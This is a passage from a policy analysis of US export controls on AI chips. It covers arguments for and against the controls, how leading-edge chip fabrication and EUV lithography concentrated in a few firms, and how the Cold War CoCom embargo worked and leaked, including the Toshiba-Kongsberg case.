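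Critics can draw historical cases from James Lewis, who writes for CEPA, a Washington think tank. When the United States blocked satellite exports to China and put heavy conditions on sales to Europe, the European Union subsidised its own component makers, and some smaller American suppliers left the business. Turkey could not buy American drones, so it built an industry that now competes with them. American software makers were losing ground to foreign rivals until Washington lifted its encryption restrictions in 1999, then came to dominate.

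Lewis describes each case in a few sentences and doesn't separate the effect of the controls from other causes. For example, he blames the controls for the decline of American machine-tool makers, but those firms were also losing customers to Japanese competitors in the 1980s. In each case, capable firms elsewhere could supply the product or learn to make it within a few years, so the cases are a good guide to AI chips only if the same is true of chip-making. The encryption case also suggests that an exporter can recover once controls end, at least where buyers can switch easily.

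### Whether sales to China would help

The most direct reply to the captive-market argument is that production, rather than demand, limits Huawei's sales. If Huawei already sells every AI chip it can produce, keeping Nvidia out brings it no extra sales this year, and letting Nvidia in would add to China's total compute. In that case, the controls on equipment matter more, because they limit how many chips Huawei can get made. The reply is weaker over a longer period, because assured demand gives investors a reason to finance new fabs and Chinese toolmakers, which could eventually raise that limit.

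Beijing's conduct also complicates the argument. Nvidia's share was zero in October 2025, even though Washington had agreed in July to license the H20 again. In 2026, EconoTimes reports, Chinese restrictions prevented Nvidia from selling all the H200s for which it had American licences. Castro takes this resistance as proof that the controls have convinced China to leave American suppliers for good. It could equally mean that the Chinese government would have protected Huawei anyway, in which case relaxing the controls would win back few customers. These sales cannot show which explanation is right, because they all took place after years of American controls.

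The claim that export controls reduce research funding is weaker for Nvidia than for other companies. According to CSIS, American and allied makers of chips and equipment lost substantial revenue of the kind that pays for the industry's research. But in May 2026, when Huang said that Nvidia had "largely conceded" China to Huawei, the company reported quarterly revenue of $81.62 billion, up 85% in a year, and announced an $80 billion share buyback, according to a CNBC report carried by Ubiratã Online. A company that can plan a buyback of that size is not short of money for research. In the following quarter, H200 shipments to Chinese customers made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue. The argument is stronger for smaller firms that cannot find other buyers, and it would apply to Nvidia too if demand elsewhere fell.

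### Doubts about hardware as the target

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls alone "will largely fail" to slow Chinese AI, and gives three reasons why chips are not a permanent chokepoint. Rising demand makes smuggling more profitable. Developers increasingly improve models through more efficient algorithms and better use of memory. And the benefits of AI depend on how quickly a society adopts it, and smaller models on ordinary chips may be enough for that.

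Sastry and colleagues' reply on algorithms, that the developer with the most compute still stays ahead, applies here too. The point about adoption is harder to answer, because a country could be behind at the frontier and still gain most of the economic benefit. Chatham House proposes combining export controls with compute thresholds for training, limits on who may run queries on advanced models, and identity checks on cloud customers. These measures would move policy from denying access towards overseeing use, but they still rely on someone knowing who uses large amounts of compute.

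### Where the two views part

Both sides expect some smuggling and some Chinese progress. They make different predictions on five points.

1. How lasting the concentration is. Supporters expect the few firms at the chokepoints to stay well ahead of Chinese rivals through the years that matter most for AI. Critics expect China to replace or work around enough steps in that time to make chips that are good enough, if not the best.
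2. How much past controls slowed their targets. If supporters are right, the Soviet Union would have been noticeably closer to the West in electronics without CoCom. Critics expect the evidence to show a gap almost as wide, because the Soviet economy used technology badly wherever it came from.
3. Whether controls speed up substitution. Supporters expect China to make fewer advanced chips than it would have made without controls, because losing foreign tools costs it more than the added motivation brings. Critics predict that after an initial setback it will make more.
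4. Whether coalitions hold. Supporters think the United States can keep the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers in line through shared security interests and, if necessary, the foreign direct product rule. Critics predict widening differences between national rules, more exceptions, and foreign firms that design out American technology.
5. Whether denial helps or harms later oversight of AI. Supporters expect a larger lead to give the United States and its allies more power to set terms for advanced AI. Critics expect denial to use up that power, because a country with its own supply chain has no need to accept conditions from anyone else's. Lewis points out that while American satellites flew on Chinese rockets, dozens of American experts could inspect the rockets and monitor the launches. When the sales stopped, the United States lost that access.

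## How chip fabrication came to rest with a few firms

How long the concentration of chip-making will last depends on what caused it. Around 2000, more than twenty firms could make logic chips (the kind that compute rather than store data) at the newest node. They included IBM, AMD, Motorola, Texas Instruments, Fujitsu and Toshiba. Most dropped out because the next factory would have cost more than they could expect to earn from it. No government set out to reduce their number.

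### From more than twenty firms to three

AMD moved its fabs into a new company, GlobalFoundries, in 2009, and IBM transferred its own fabs there in 2015. According to the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, GlobalFoundries expected to begin trial production at 7 nanometres in spring 2018, then cancelled the node that August. Paolo Gargini, who headed the industry's technology roadmap, told the magazine that only a company with revenue of probably $30 billion a year or more could afford to stay at the leading edge. Wong and Plummer write in *Implications of Technology Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* that UMC, a large Taiwanese foundry, made the same choice as GlobalFoundries.

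Firms that dropped out also lost the income they would have needed to return. EMSNow's *Revenue per Wafer Rising As Demand Grows for sub-7nm IC Processes* compares revenue per wafer at pure-play foundries (those that sell no chips of their own) in 2014 and 2019. It rose 13% at TSMC, the only one with a 7-nanometre process. It fell 2% at GlobalFoundries, 14% at UMC and 19% at China's SMIC, none of which had got past 12 or 14 nanometres.

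All three firms still at the leading edge have now reached what they call 2 nanometres. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung had devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC. TSMC's first revenue from the node came in the second quarter, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). However, the 2-nanometre label overstates Intel's progress, since Troadec, an analyst at the market research firm Yole Group, puts the performance of Intel's newest process close to that of TSMC's 3-nanometre one.

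| Node and date | Firms producing it | Firms that stopped short | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14/12 nm, 2019 | TSMC, Samsung, Intel, GlobalFoundries, UMC, SMIC | Most of the field of 2000 | EMSNow; Communications of the ACM |
| 7 nm class, 2018–19 | TSMC, Samsung, Intel (under the label 10 nm) | GlobalFoundries, UMC, SMIC | Communications of the ACM; EMSNow |
| Below 10 nm at commercial scale, 2023 | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | GlobalFoundries, UMC | Wong and Plummer |
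| 2 nm class, 2026 | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | | TechInsights; TrendForce |

SMIC has since made 7-nanometre chips with DUV tools, but it has no EUV machines.

### Why a fab has to be full

Engineers call the rise in factory costs Rock's law. *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*, a paper from the law and economics think tank ICLE, puts the cost of an advanced fab at a few million dollars in the late 1960s, the low billions in the early 2000s, and $10–20 billion or more today. The owner has to commit that money years before knowing how much customers will order.

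A rough calculation shows why such a fab needs enormous volume. Suppose it costs $20 billion and the owner writes that off over five years, a common accounting life for chipmaking tools. (The building lasts longer, so this overstates the cost somewhat.) For output, OECD's *The chip landscape* gives an average of 72,000 wafers a month for advanced logic fabs, measured in 8-inch equivalents. That is about 32,000 of the 12-inch wafers these fabs actually use. Then:

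depreciation per wafer = $4 billion a year ÷ (32,000 × 12 wafers) ≈ $10,400

If the fab is half full, the figure doubles to about $20,800. At 5,000 wafers a month it is about $67,000, before the owner pays for staff, silicon, electricity or research. A rival with a full fab can charge prices that would ruin the owner of a half-empty one.

The extra depreciation matters less for AI chips. A 12-inch wafer has room for about 60 processors the size of Nvidia's H100, so depreciation comes to roughly $170 per processor in the full fab and $1,100 in the one running 5,000 wafers a month, ignoring defects. No phone maker would accept an increase that large, but a buyer of processors that sell for tens of thousands of dollars might, and a government that wanted its own supply certainly could. Cost therefore explains why companies left the leading edge, but it would deter a state much less.

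A single large fab outside the controls could supply a country's AI developers, provided it had the tools, a decent yield (the share of chips that work) and enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The full fab in the example could produce about 23 million H100-sized processors a year before defects, well above the 14.3 million AI accelerators that Harithas projected for the whole United States at the end of 2025.

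### Foundries and the advantage of volume

Until the 1980s most chip companies designed and manufactured their own products. TSMC, founded in 1987, offered to manufacture for anyone. It began with older processes and grew, in Gargini's words, by "taking the rejects from the leading semiconductor companies", but by about 2000 it had nearly caught up with them.

According to ICLE, the split between chip design and manufacturing became practical when design software adopted common languages and foundries began to issue process design kits, which let outside engineers fit a chip to a foundry's process without learning its secrets. Designers could then pay by the wafer instead of building a fab, and the number of design companies grew from dozens to thousands. The same change concentrated fabrication, because a foundry could combine these companies' orders and keep its machines busy when any one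 customer's sales fell.

Fabs also improve with volume. Every wafer gives engineers evidence about where defects arise, so the fab that processes the most wafers finds and fixes them soonest. Raising the yield from 50% to 80% gives a fab 60% more working chips from the same wafers and machines. Customers then prefer that fab, and their orders give it more wafers to learn from.

TSMC spent about $29 billion on plant and equipment in 2024. In the second quarter of 2026, UMC's revenue was under $2.2 billion, or less than $9 billion a year at that rate. Samsung's foundry business took in $3.26 billion that quarter, so both fall well short of Gargini's $30 billion a year. Samsung can afford the leading edge because the group also earns money from memory and phones. Intel relies mainly on sales of its own processors, and the US government now owns a stake in it. Of TSMC, Samsung and Intel, only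 TSMC pays for the leading edge from foundry work alone.

### How ASML became the only maker of EUV machines

Lithography ended up with even fewer firms than fabrication. For years chipmakers could not move past light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, because the next step, to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nanometres, required a different kind of machine. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so an EUV tool works in a vacuum, uses mirrors instead of lenses, and produces the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. In the meantime, fabs got finer features from the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) method, partly by putting water between the lens and the wafer. EUV entered production only with the 7-nanometre generation, about three decades after the first experiments.

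Few companies could pay for research that took so long to earn anything. Nikon and Canon of Japan led the lithography market in the late 1980s. In the 1990s American national laboratories did much of the early EUV work with Intel and other chipmakers, and the US government allowed ASML to join but not the two Japanese firms. Nikon later gave up its own EUV programme. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought shares in ASML and helped pay for its research, so the only likely customers had all backed the same supplier. ASML also bought Cymer, the Californian company that makes the light source, and such American parts help bring the Dutch company's machines under US export law.

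The newest EUV lithography machines, called high-NA, cost more than $400 million each. A competitor would have to match the light source, the mirrors and the precision engineering, then persuade a chipmaker to risk a $20 billion fab on an untried tool.

### Suppliers in 2025 and 2026

The AI boom has strengthened most of these positions. Evertiq's *2Q25 foundry revenue surges 14.6%* (2025), which reports TrendForce's figures, gives TSMC 70.2% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2025 and Samsung 7.3%. A year later, TrendForce put TSMC at 72.5% and Samsung at 5.9%. Counterpoint Research's *Global semiconductor foundry market share*, which defines the market slightly differently, shows TSMC rising from 65% to 73% in two years. Both series cover every node, old and new, and leave out most of what Intel makes for itself, so they are a poor guide to the leading edge, where UMC and GlobalFoundries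 don't compete.

ASML remains the only supplier of EUV machines. In July, ASML (2026) said it could build about 65 of the standard type in 2026. It planned to build 30% more in 2027, or about 85, and was looking into a further 30% increase in 2028, to about 110. By October even this was too little to meet demand in full, according to *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The company's third-quarter sales reached €11.7 billion, up from €7.5 billion a year earlier.

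Three firms make nearly all HBM, but their shares are changing quickly. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK hynix at 64% of revenue in the second quarter of 2025, Micron at 21% and Samsung at 15%. A year later the shares were 50%, 18% and 33%. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports that the broker Bernstein estimates from Korean export statistics that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, with sales of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. Which Korean company leads makes little difference for export controls.

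But memory may be easier to enter than logic. Wong and Plummer point out that memory makers build to common industry specifications, so a buyer can swap one supplier's chips for another's. They think this is partly why Chinese firms have done better in memory than in logic. The Chinese maker CXMT increased its share of the whole DRAM market from 4% to 10% in the year to mid-2026, though it does not yet appear in Counterpoint's HBM figures.

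In advanced packaging, TSMC is again the main supplier for AI chips, through a process called CoWoS. Market shares are harder to determine for packaging, and the OECD says the measurement of this stage needs more work. It also says that a company that has designed a chip around one foundry's process and packaging would have to change both to switch foundries. In design software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA have about three-quarters of the world market. The first two are American, and the third is a German-owned business that grew out of an American one.

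### Most of the industry looks different

Chip-making as a whole is far less concentrated. The OECD calculates that the ten largest companies hold around 50% of the world's wafer capacity. It presents this as a large share, which it is by the standards of most industries, but other companies still hold the remaining half. In Japan alone, 73 companies run at least one fab. Of the 810 working fabs whose products the OECD could classify, 48 can make logic chips below 20 nanometres, a generous definition of advanced. According to Wong and Plummer, nodes below 10 nanometres made up less than 5% of world capacity in 2019.

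The two commercial databases behind the OECD's figures differ on which nodes a given company offers, and they tend to overstate capacity at the smallest node in each fab. The OECD also suspects that they miss some Chinese capacity. But the gap between three firms and several dozen is too wide for database errors to explain.

The chokepoint covers a small part of the industry. If a government tried to deny a rival ordinary microcontrollers or power chips, the rival could buy them from many other sellers, including some in China. Most weapons use chips of this kind. A Javelin anti-tank missile needs more than 250 chips, but few military systems depend on the newest node. Controls at the leading edge can restrict the training of large AI models much more easily than missile production, so the case for them is weaker when it rests on conventional weapons than when it rests on compute.

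### The Cold War industry was the other way round

In October 1981 Michael Boretsky, an adviser at the US Commerce Department, told a seminar in Milan that semiconductor technology was for practical purposes "strictly U.S.-made". In *Contributions of the Electronic Semiconductor Technology to the U.S*, Boretsky (1981) counted 19 pivotal innovations, 18 of them from the United States, and 39 significant ones, 37 of them American.

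Semiconductor production had already spread beyond the United States by 1980. That year the United States made about 63% of the total by value, Japan 22%, Europe 12% and the other countries in the data the rest, although American companies owned a good part of the European output. Boretsky also found that foreign inventors were closing the gap in American patents on integrated circuits, mostly because of Japan and the Netherlands. The Netherlands was making the greatest effort of any country he listed, relative to the size of its economy. Its largest electronics company, Philips, helped to found ASML in 1984.

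Americans had a monopoly on the inventions, but the US government did not control supply, because putting an invention into production was fairly cheap in those years. American companies licensed their patents widely, engineers moved between firms, and a new fab cost a small fraction of today's price. During the 1980s Japanese companies overtook American ones in memory chips and in lithography. By then companies in several countries sold many of the electronic goods on CoCom's list, and the embargo worked only if all of their governments blocked the sale.

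Inventions now come from many countries, but very few firms produce each critical item. One government can block the sale of EUV machines because nobody else can fill the order. This is an advantage over CoCom, so supporters of the present controls can fairly discount some of the Cold War leakage. But the advantage belongs to whichever government has the supplier. If the Netherlands decided to sell, the United States could not turn to another supplier and would have to rely on persuasion or on the American parts in the machine. A coalition with a single supplier at a key step therefore has less room than CoCom did for cheating by one member on one product.

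### New sites and new firms

Governments are now paying to change where chips are made. TSMC originally planned to spend $65 billion on three fabs in Phoenix, Arizona, and the plan has since grown. Samsung is building in Texas at an estimated cost of $37 billion. TSMC has also opened a fab in Kumamoto, Japan, which started with older logic chips. In the OECD's data for September 2025, American capacity in advanced logic was 54% of Taiwan's. It will be 72% if companies finish everything they had planned or begun in both places.

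The planned expansion of chip-making in the United States would matter a great deal in an earthquake or a blockade of Taiwan, but less to a buyer looking for an independent source, because the companies are the same. Micron, Texas Instruments, TSMC, Intel and Samsung account for more than 90% of the expansion, counting all types of chip. A Chinese designer whom TSMC turns away in Taiwan will also be turned away in Arizona. Moving production to American soil gives Washington more control, since it can regulate those fabs directly instead of through rules about foreign-made goods.

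A new firm would change more. The most ambitious is Rapidus, a Japanese company with heavy state funding that aims to use IBM technology to make 2-nanometre chips in volume from 2027. Intel is also spending heavily to become a foundry for other designers. If either succeeds, Nvidia and other designers will have an alternative to TSMC and Samsung, and prices may fall. But neither would give China a way round the export controls, because Intel is subject to American law and Rapidus to Japanese law. The controls already depend on Japan's cooperation over chipmaking equipment. Both firms also buy their EUV machines from ASML.

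Plans like these often fail. The OECD mentions Intel's fab in Magdeburg, Germany, and Samsung's expansion at Pyeongtaek, South Korea, as projects that databases listed as likely before the companies shelved or delayed them. Rapidus has to find customers for a process with no commercial record while TSMC offers them a proven one. If its fab runs half empty, its fixed costs will be spread over fewer chips, making each one more expensive to produce.

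ICLE cautions against reading too much into market shares because the leader can fall behind at any new node, as Intel did at 10 nanometres while TSMC invested early in EUV. It is right that leadership can change, as the shift in HBM during 2026 also shows. Its argument is less convincing as a forecast of how many firms will compete, because the number of competitors has fallen for 25 years and the winners have nearly always been firms already in the field. For export controls, the number of firms and their location matter more than their ranking.

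### A circumstance more than a precedent

Costs concentrated this industry far more than policy did. Governments played some part, since Taiwan's helped to found TSMC and Washington's choice of partners for EUV research favoured ASML. But none of them was trying to create a chokepoint for controlling AI, and it already existed by the time they looked for one. That makes chips a doubtful precedent for governing other technologies through their supply, because a government that can copy a treaty or a licensing system still can't easily reproduce a thousandfold rise in the cost of a factory.

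An accidental chokepoint can still outlast a deliberate one. CoCom ended when its members no longer wanted it, whereas the price of a fab depends on chips continuing to improve, not on anyone's agreement. Willy Shih, a professor of management at Harvard, told Communications of the ACM that Chinese firms were struggling at the leading edge but catching up on older technologies, and the magazine noted that a slowdown there would give them more of a chance. If transistors stop improving, a follower need only reach a fixed level of technology. The high cost of entry will deter it only if it has to make a profit, and a state-backed firm may not. The harder obstacle is the EUV machine, along with the years of production experience needed to use it well.

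## How the Cold War controls on electronics worked and leaked

With no single supplier to lean on, CoCom depended on governments agreeing what to withhold and then making their own exporters comply.

### A committee without a treaty

In 1949 Congress passed the Export Control Act, and the United States and six Western European governments formed a group, CoCom, to coordinate their restrictions. It began work in Paris on 1 January 1950. Japan and the rest of NATO except Iceland eventually joined, and Australia joined in 1989.

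As Wrubel explains in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (1989), CoCom was a "gentlemen's agreement". Each government applied the controls through its own laws and could depart from the agreed controls. The members kept the proceedings secret, partly to hide sensitive information from the Soviets and partly to avoid political opposition at home. Richard Perle, a Pentagon official who wanted CoCom strengthened, said its secretariat had about a dozen people and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year. Until 1976, CoCom had no computer system, simultaneous translation or military advisers.

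Decisions had to be unanimous, so any member could block another's request to sell a listed product. Marks writes in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* that the United States used this veto most often. But a single reluctant government could also keep a new item off the lists. The Battle Act of 1951 gave Washington some leverage by cutting off American aid to countries that let embargoed goods through. This leverage weakened as Western Europe recovered and stopped needing the aid.

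China faced a stricter embargo. After China entered the Korean War, the United States led efforts to create a parallel body, ChinCom, whose extra restrictions became known as the China differential. According to Galeev and Sastry, CoCom was meant for a long contest with another superpower, while ChinCom was meant to punish China for its part in the war. The members folded ChinCom into CoCom in 1957, but the United States kept tougher rules of its own until President Nixon's opening to Beijing. By the 1980s, Washington was treating China as a counterweight to Moscow. China could receive technology at twice the level the Soviet Union had been allowed before it invaded Afghanistan, and from 1983 the most lenient of three American licensing categories included computers and semiconductor equipment.

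### Lists, thresholds and exceptions

CoCom had separate lists for atomic energy, munitions and dual-use goods. The dual-use list covered computers and chip-making machines. CoCom did not publish its lists, but exporters could infer much of their content from the members' national regulations.

Like today's rules, the lists relied on technical thresholds. For computers, the main measure by the 1970s was the processing data rate, in millions of bits per second. It combined a machine's speed with the length of the numbers it handled, much as total processing performance (TPP) does for AI chips. For computer-controlled machine tools, the measure was the number of axes, the independent directions in which the machine can move the cutting tool or the workpiece. More axes allow it to cut more complex curves. Members could not sell the Soviet bloc a machine tool with three or more independent axes,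 according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014).

A government could ask for an exception if it showed that an item had lost its military significance or was unlikely to have a military use. Some computer sales also came with safeguards, which the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976) describes. For small and medium-sized computers, a representative of the seller visited occasionally. For large ones, the seller had to keep staff on site and submit detailed monthly accounts of how the customer used the machine.

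The board had a low opinion of this arrangement. It required a company to inform on its own customer, and employees who did so in the Soviet Union had no diplomatic protection. Even a diligent inspector might not notice that a general-purpose computer had spent some of its time on weapons design. Proposals to let China use AI chips under supervision face the same difficulty.

### The Bucy report and the control of know-how

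The board's analysis is known as the Bucy report, after Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments, who chaired the task force that wrote it. Most members came from industry or the Pentagon, and Gordon Moore of Intel sat on the semiconductor panel. The Bucy report put controlling know-how before controlling products because a product gives its buyer one capability, while the knowledge behind it can lead to many more. A government also cannot take knowledge back once a company has taught it.

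The task force ranked 17 ways of transferring technology by how much the recipient learns. Turnkey factories, which the supplier builds and hands over ready to run, ranked highest, followed by licences that came with extensive teaching and by joint ventures. Sales of finished products ranked near the bottom because the panels believed engineers could rarely work out current manufacturing methods by taking a product apart. The government was paying equal attention to everything. Its licensing office received more than 200 applications a day, of which only 20 to 25 concerned communist countries. Bucy's group wanted the government to approve most product sales quickly, shorten CoCom's list drastically and concentrate on the few transactions that taught the buyer something important.

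The group also proposed a test based on the speed of change. The government should block a sale that would give the buyer a revolutionary advance, but a sale might do little harm if the buyer would soon make the same advance in small steps anyway. Controls would therefore most slow the spread of fast-moving technologies, which then included semiconductors.

In practice the Defense Department was more eager to expand controls on know-how than to reduce controls on products. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the department used the report as the basis for a Military Critical Technologies List covering fifteen broad areas, including computer networking, software and sensors. It then pressed the allies to adopt similar controls.

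The report also anticipated today's controls on chipmaking equipment. It gave high priority to "keystone" equipment, meaning a machine that completes a production line whose other equipment is general-purpose and easy to buy. ASML's EUV machine is an extreme example. But the task force ranked production equipment sold without instruction only in the middle, because a buyer cannot learn from a machine alone how to design a chip or run the whole process. The October 2022 rules restrict both equipment and American help. The two are also harder to separate now, because lithography machines depend on maintenance and software updates from their maker.

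The task force's report warned that governments should never rely on a buyer's promise to use manufacturing equipment only for civilian goods, because a machine that can make military products will remain able to make them. The present rules face the same problem, since a Chinese fab that buys a DUV machine for older nodes can try to use it for newer ones.

### A tight embargo and its loosening

CoCom began with a near-total embargo. During the 1960s the members settled on a narrower list of militarily significant goods, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* judges that it worked reasonably well. Washington mostly accepted its allies' wish for a short list and in return negotiated with them over enforcement.

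That discipline weakened in the 1970s, when the Nixon administration and European governments saw trade as a way to improve relations with Moscow. Requests for exceptions rose into the thousands each year. The United States made many of them itself, which weakened the embargo and encouraged other members to ask for more. Yet GAO, the congressional audit agency, found in *Export Controls* that CoCom partners resented America's slow decisions and inflexible position on what to control.

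The best-known American sale of the period was the Bryant company's precision grinding machines, which made the tiny ball bearings used in missile guidance. A CIA report of April 1982, which the Congressional Research Service reprinted in *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982), concluded that the machines let the Soviet Union produce such bearings in volume sooner than it otherwise could have. But the CIA noted that several other countries sold similar, slower machines, and that a few of those machines would have been enough. The Soviets could probably even have used their own machines, if they had taken longer and discarded an abnormally large share of the bearings. An American refusal would have raised their costs and perhaps delayed them, but would not have denied them the bearings.

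Western export policy hardened after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. Some of the invading troops rode in trucks from the Kama River plant, which Western companies had supplied with more than $1.5 billion of equipment and technology. President Carter suspended new licences for dual-use goods, and the United States pressed its partners to tighten their controls too. In January 1982, after the military crackdown in Poland, CoCom held its first high-level meeting since its founding and agreed to tighten the rules on computer technology.

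The United States could do little alone to keep advanced technology from the Soviet Union. A Rand Corporation study by Thane Gustafson found that American exports of advanced machinery to the Soviet Union were about a tenth of those from West Germany, France and Japan. Fred Iklé, a senior Pentagon official, threatened to withhold American technology from allies that let it reach the Soviet Union.

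The worst quarrel came when the American sanctions over Poland hit European companies working on a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. The Reagan administration feared that its allies would become dependent on that gas. The sanctions were costing Britain jobs, and its prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." France's foreign minister talked of the beginning of the end of the Atlantic alliance. Because the European governments refused to comply, the Soviet Union was almost unaffected. The sanctions were not CoCom controls, but they made American officials' arguments about security look to many Europeans like a cover for foreign policy.

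### What the Soviet Union obtained

In 1963 the KGB set up Directorate T to acquire Western technology, including the means to make integrated circuits, without waiting for exceptions to the export controls. By the early 1980s about 1,000 of its officers and agents worldwide worked on this, including about 60 at the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley and 100 at the embassy in Tokyo.

John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, said in 1982 that about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands had come through the intelligence services, including material they had gathered openly. The figure covers only what the Soviets got, so it does not measure what share of the technology they wanted was unavailable to them.

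The CIA's April 1982 report said that the Soviet bloc had acquired hundreds of pieces of chipmaking equipment, worth hundreds of millions of dollars, over more than ten years. The equipment covered every stage of production, from growing silicon crystals and making masks to etching, assembly and testing. The CIA estimated that this equipment and know-how, if combined, could meet all of the Soviet military's needs for high-quality microelectronics, or half of the country's total needs. That estimate depended on the Soviets being able to turn machines from different sources into a working production line.

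In September 1985, the Defense Department released a fuller account without saying who had written it. Gates (1985), in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, hinted to recipients that the account came from the CIA, where he was deputy director for intelligence. By then the count of chipmaking machines had passed 2,500.

The paper describes two Soviet programmes. One, under the Military Industrial Commission, collected documents and single pieces of equipment for designers to study. Each year it had about half a billion roubles (roughly $1.4 billion) to spend and brought in 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware and 100,000 documents. The other diverted larger quantities of manufacturing and test equipment for direct use in factories.

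Under the first programme, for example, the commission set aside 4.5 million roubles in the early 1980s for an American machine that tested memory chips. The collectors obtained one, and engineers saved several hundred man-years of work by copying its design. They could also use the tester to help copy Western chips. Soviet engineers had already made a modified version of Intel's 8080A microprocessor and given it a similar part number.

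This evidence counts against part of the Bucy report. Most of the commission's requests for technology were for hardware alone, so taking products apart was evidently useful, and the 1985 paper concluded that protecting products mattered as much as protecting know-how. But the paper also predicted that this method would soon begin to fail, because copying newer chips would mean tracing hundreds of thousands of connections and mastering the processes that made them. Bucy's panels were right on that point, but too early; a firm with a perfect drawing of a modern AI chip would still need a fab that could make it.

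The numbers may be unreliable, because the government published them while it was campaigning for tighter controls, and many came from Soviet officials who had an interest in reporting success. Early in 1982 Jonathan Bingham, the Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee on trade policy, had already dismissed the administration's account of American help to Soviet technology as nonsense. According to the 1985 paper, however, the Soviets fully or partly filled only about a third of the commission's requests each year. The paper presents this as a sign that Western security and export controls were having some effect.

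Defense Department studies estimated that the Soviet military would save $500 million to $1 billion a year if it could obtain the technology the embargo denied it, the Los Angeles Times reported in *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. By that estimate, CoCom raised the Soviet military's costs every year despite the leaks.

Two smuggling cases involved electronics directly. Between 1977 and 1980 Werner Bruchhausen, a West German businessman, used front companies in California to buy semiconductor manufacturing equipment for the Soviet bloc. In 1983 another network tried to send the Soviets a VAX, a powerful computer made by the American company Digital Equipment. Galeev and Sastry say that both cases directly helped Soviet missile and aerospace design, though customs officers in West Germany and Sweden seized much of the VAX shipment. Neither case caused a serious dispute between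 governments, and the case that did involved machine tools.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

Nuclear submarines survive by staying quiet, and their propellers are a major source of noise. Around 1980 the Soviet navy wanted milling machines that could cut large propellers more smoothly. Tekmashimport, a Soviet trading organisation with KGB links, approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki took the request to Toshiba Machine, in which the electronics company Toshiba owned just over half the shares.

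In April 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could move in nine axes at once. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, an arms manufacturer owned by the Norwegian state, provided the computers that controlled them. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis model for a civilian plant in Leningrad, and Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that its computers were for that simpler model. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Kongsberg employees then restored the machines to their full, illegal capability in the Leningrad factory. Kongsberg also signed a five-year service agreement.

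Toshiba Machine sold the Soviets four smaller five-axis machines for another $10.7 million. It described them as drilling machines, and the ministry again approved the export without question. All four were running by late 1984.

The companies wanted the money, but they also thought their competitors were cheating. Toshiba Machine had turned the Soviets down before, and changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling them similar equipment in breach of CoCom's rules. French officials later said those machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom "did not work very well". A Norwegian government inquiry gave some support to the companies' view. The Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told* reports the inquiry's finding that Kongsberg had sold most of its control units to other European countries, where they were fitted to milling equipment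 and re-exported to the Soviet Union. An exporter who expects others to break an embargo has little reason to respect it, since the buyer will get the product anyway.

Two accounts explain how the sales came to light. In one, an employee of Wako Koeki tried to blackmail the companies and then informed CoCom. In the other, American officials noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and looked for the reason. Getting the allies to act took much longer than gathering the first evidence. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), by a CIA officer whose name the agency has withheld, records that the United States raised the matter with Japan in the first half of 1986 and again that December. Japan denied the violation both times, relying the second time on information from Toshiba. Norway began a serious investigation in early 1987. Japan admitted the violation only after the story had reached the American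 press and Congress.

Japan then barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million. The police arrested several employees, and senior executives of Toshiba Machine and its parent resigned. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager.

Congress wanted to go further. Members smashed Toshiba radios outside the Capitol when the trade deficit with Japan was already causing anger. The Reagan administration opposed sanctions. In a September statement, the White House argued that the diversion of technology went beyond two companies (Reagan Library, 1987). According to a briefing paper in the CIA's files, the administration preferred to work with the two governments, which had acknowledged that their legal penalties were too weak for such an offence.

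The administration lost, and the trade act of August 1988 banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg for three years. It also barred both companies, and Toshiba Machine's parent, Toshiba, from US government business for the same period. According to Marks, the import ban did not cover the parent, so Americans could still buy Toshiba televisions and laptops. Galeev and Sastry instead describe a complete ban on Toshiba's products.

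Nobody knows how much damage the sales did. Marks cites an estimate of up to $8 billion for new American equipment to track the quieter submarines, nearly 300 times what Toshiba Machine charged for all eight machines. King's College London reports estimates ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion. Some officials had reasons to prefer the larger figures. The CIA officer recalls that many people in the Defense Department used the case, and leaked intelligence about it, to argue for more money for submarines.

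The case has one possible connection with chips. In August 1987 the CIA told the White House and the State Department of "strong—but not conclusive—evidence" that Toshiba itself had been transferring microelectronics technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. The Japanese government denied it, and some American officials found the case thin. The proven sales involved only machine tools and their controllers, so they are weak evidence about how well CoCom protected semiconductors. They are stronger evidence about coalitions, because two allied governments approved exports on the basis of false paperwork, and one of them rejected American intelligence on the matter for about a year. A single supplier with a careful government would not have faced the French competition that tempted Toshiba Machine, but someone would still have had to check what was being shipped.

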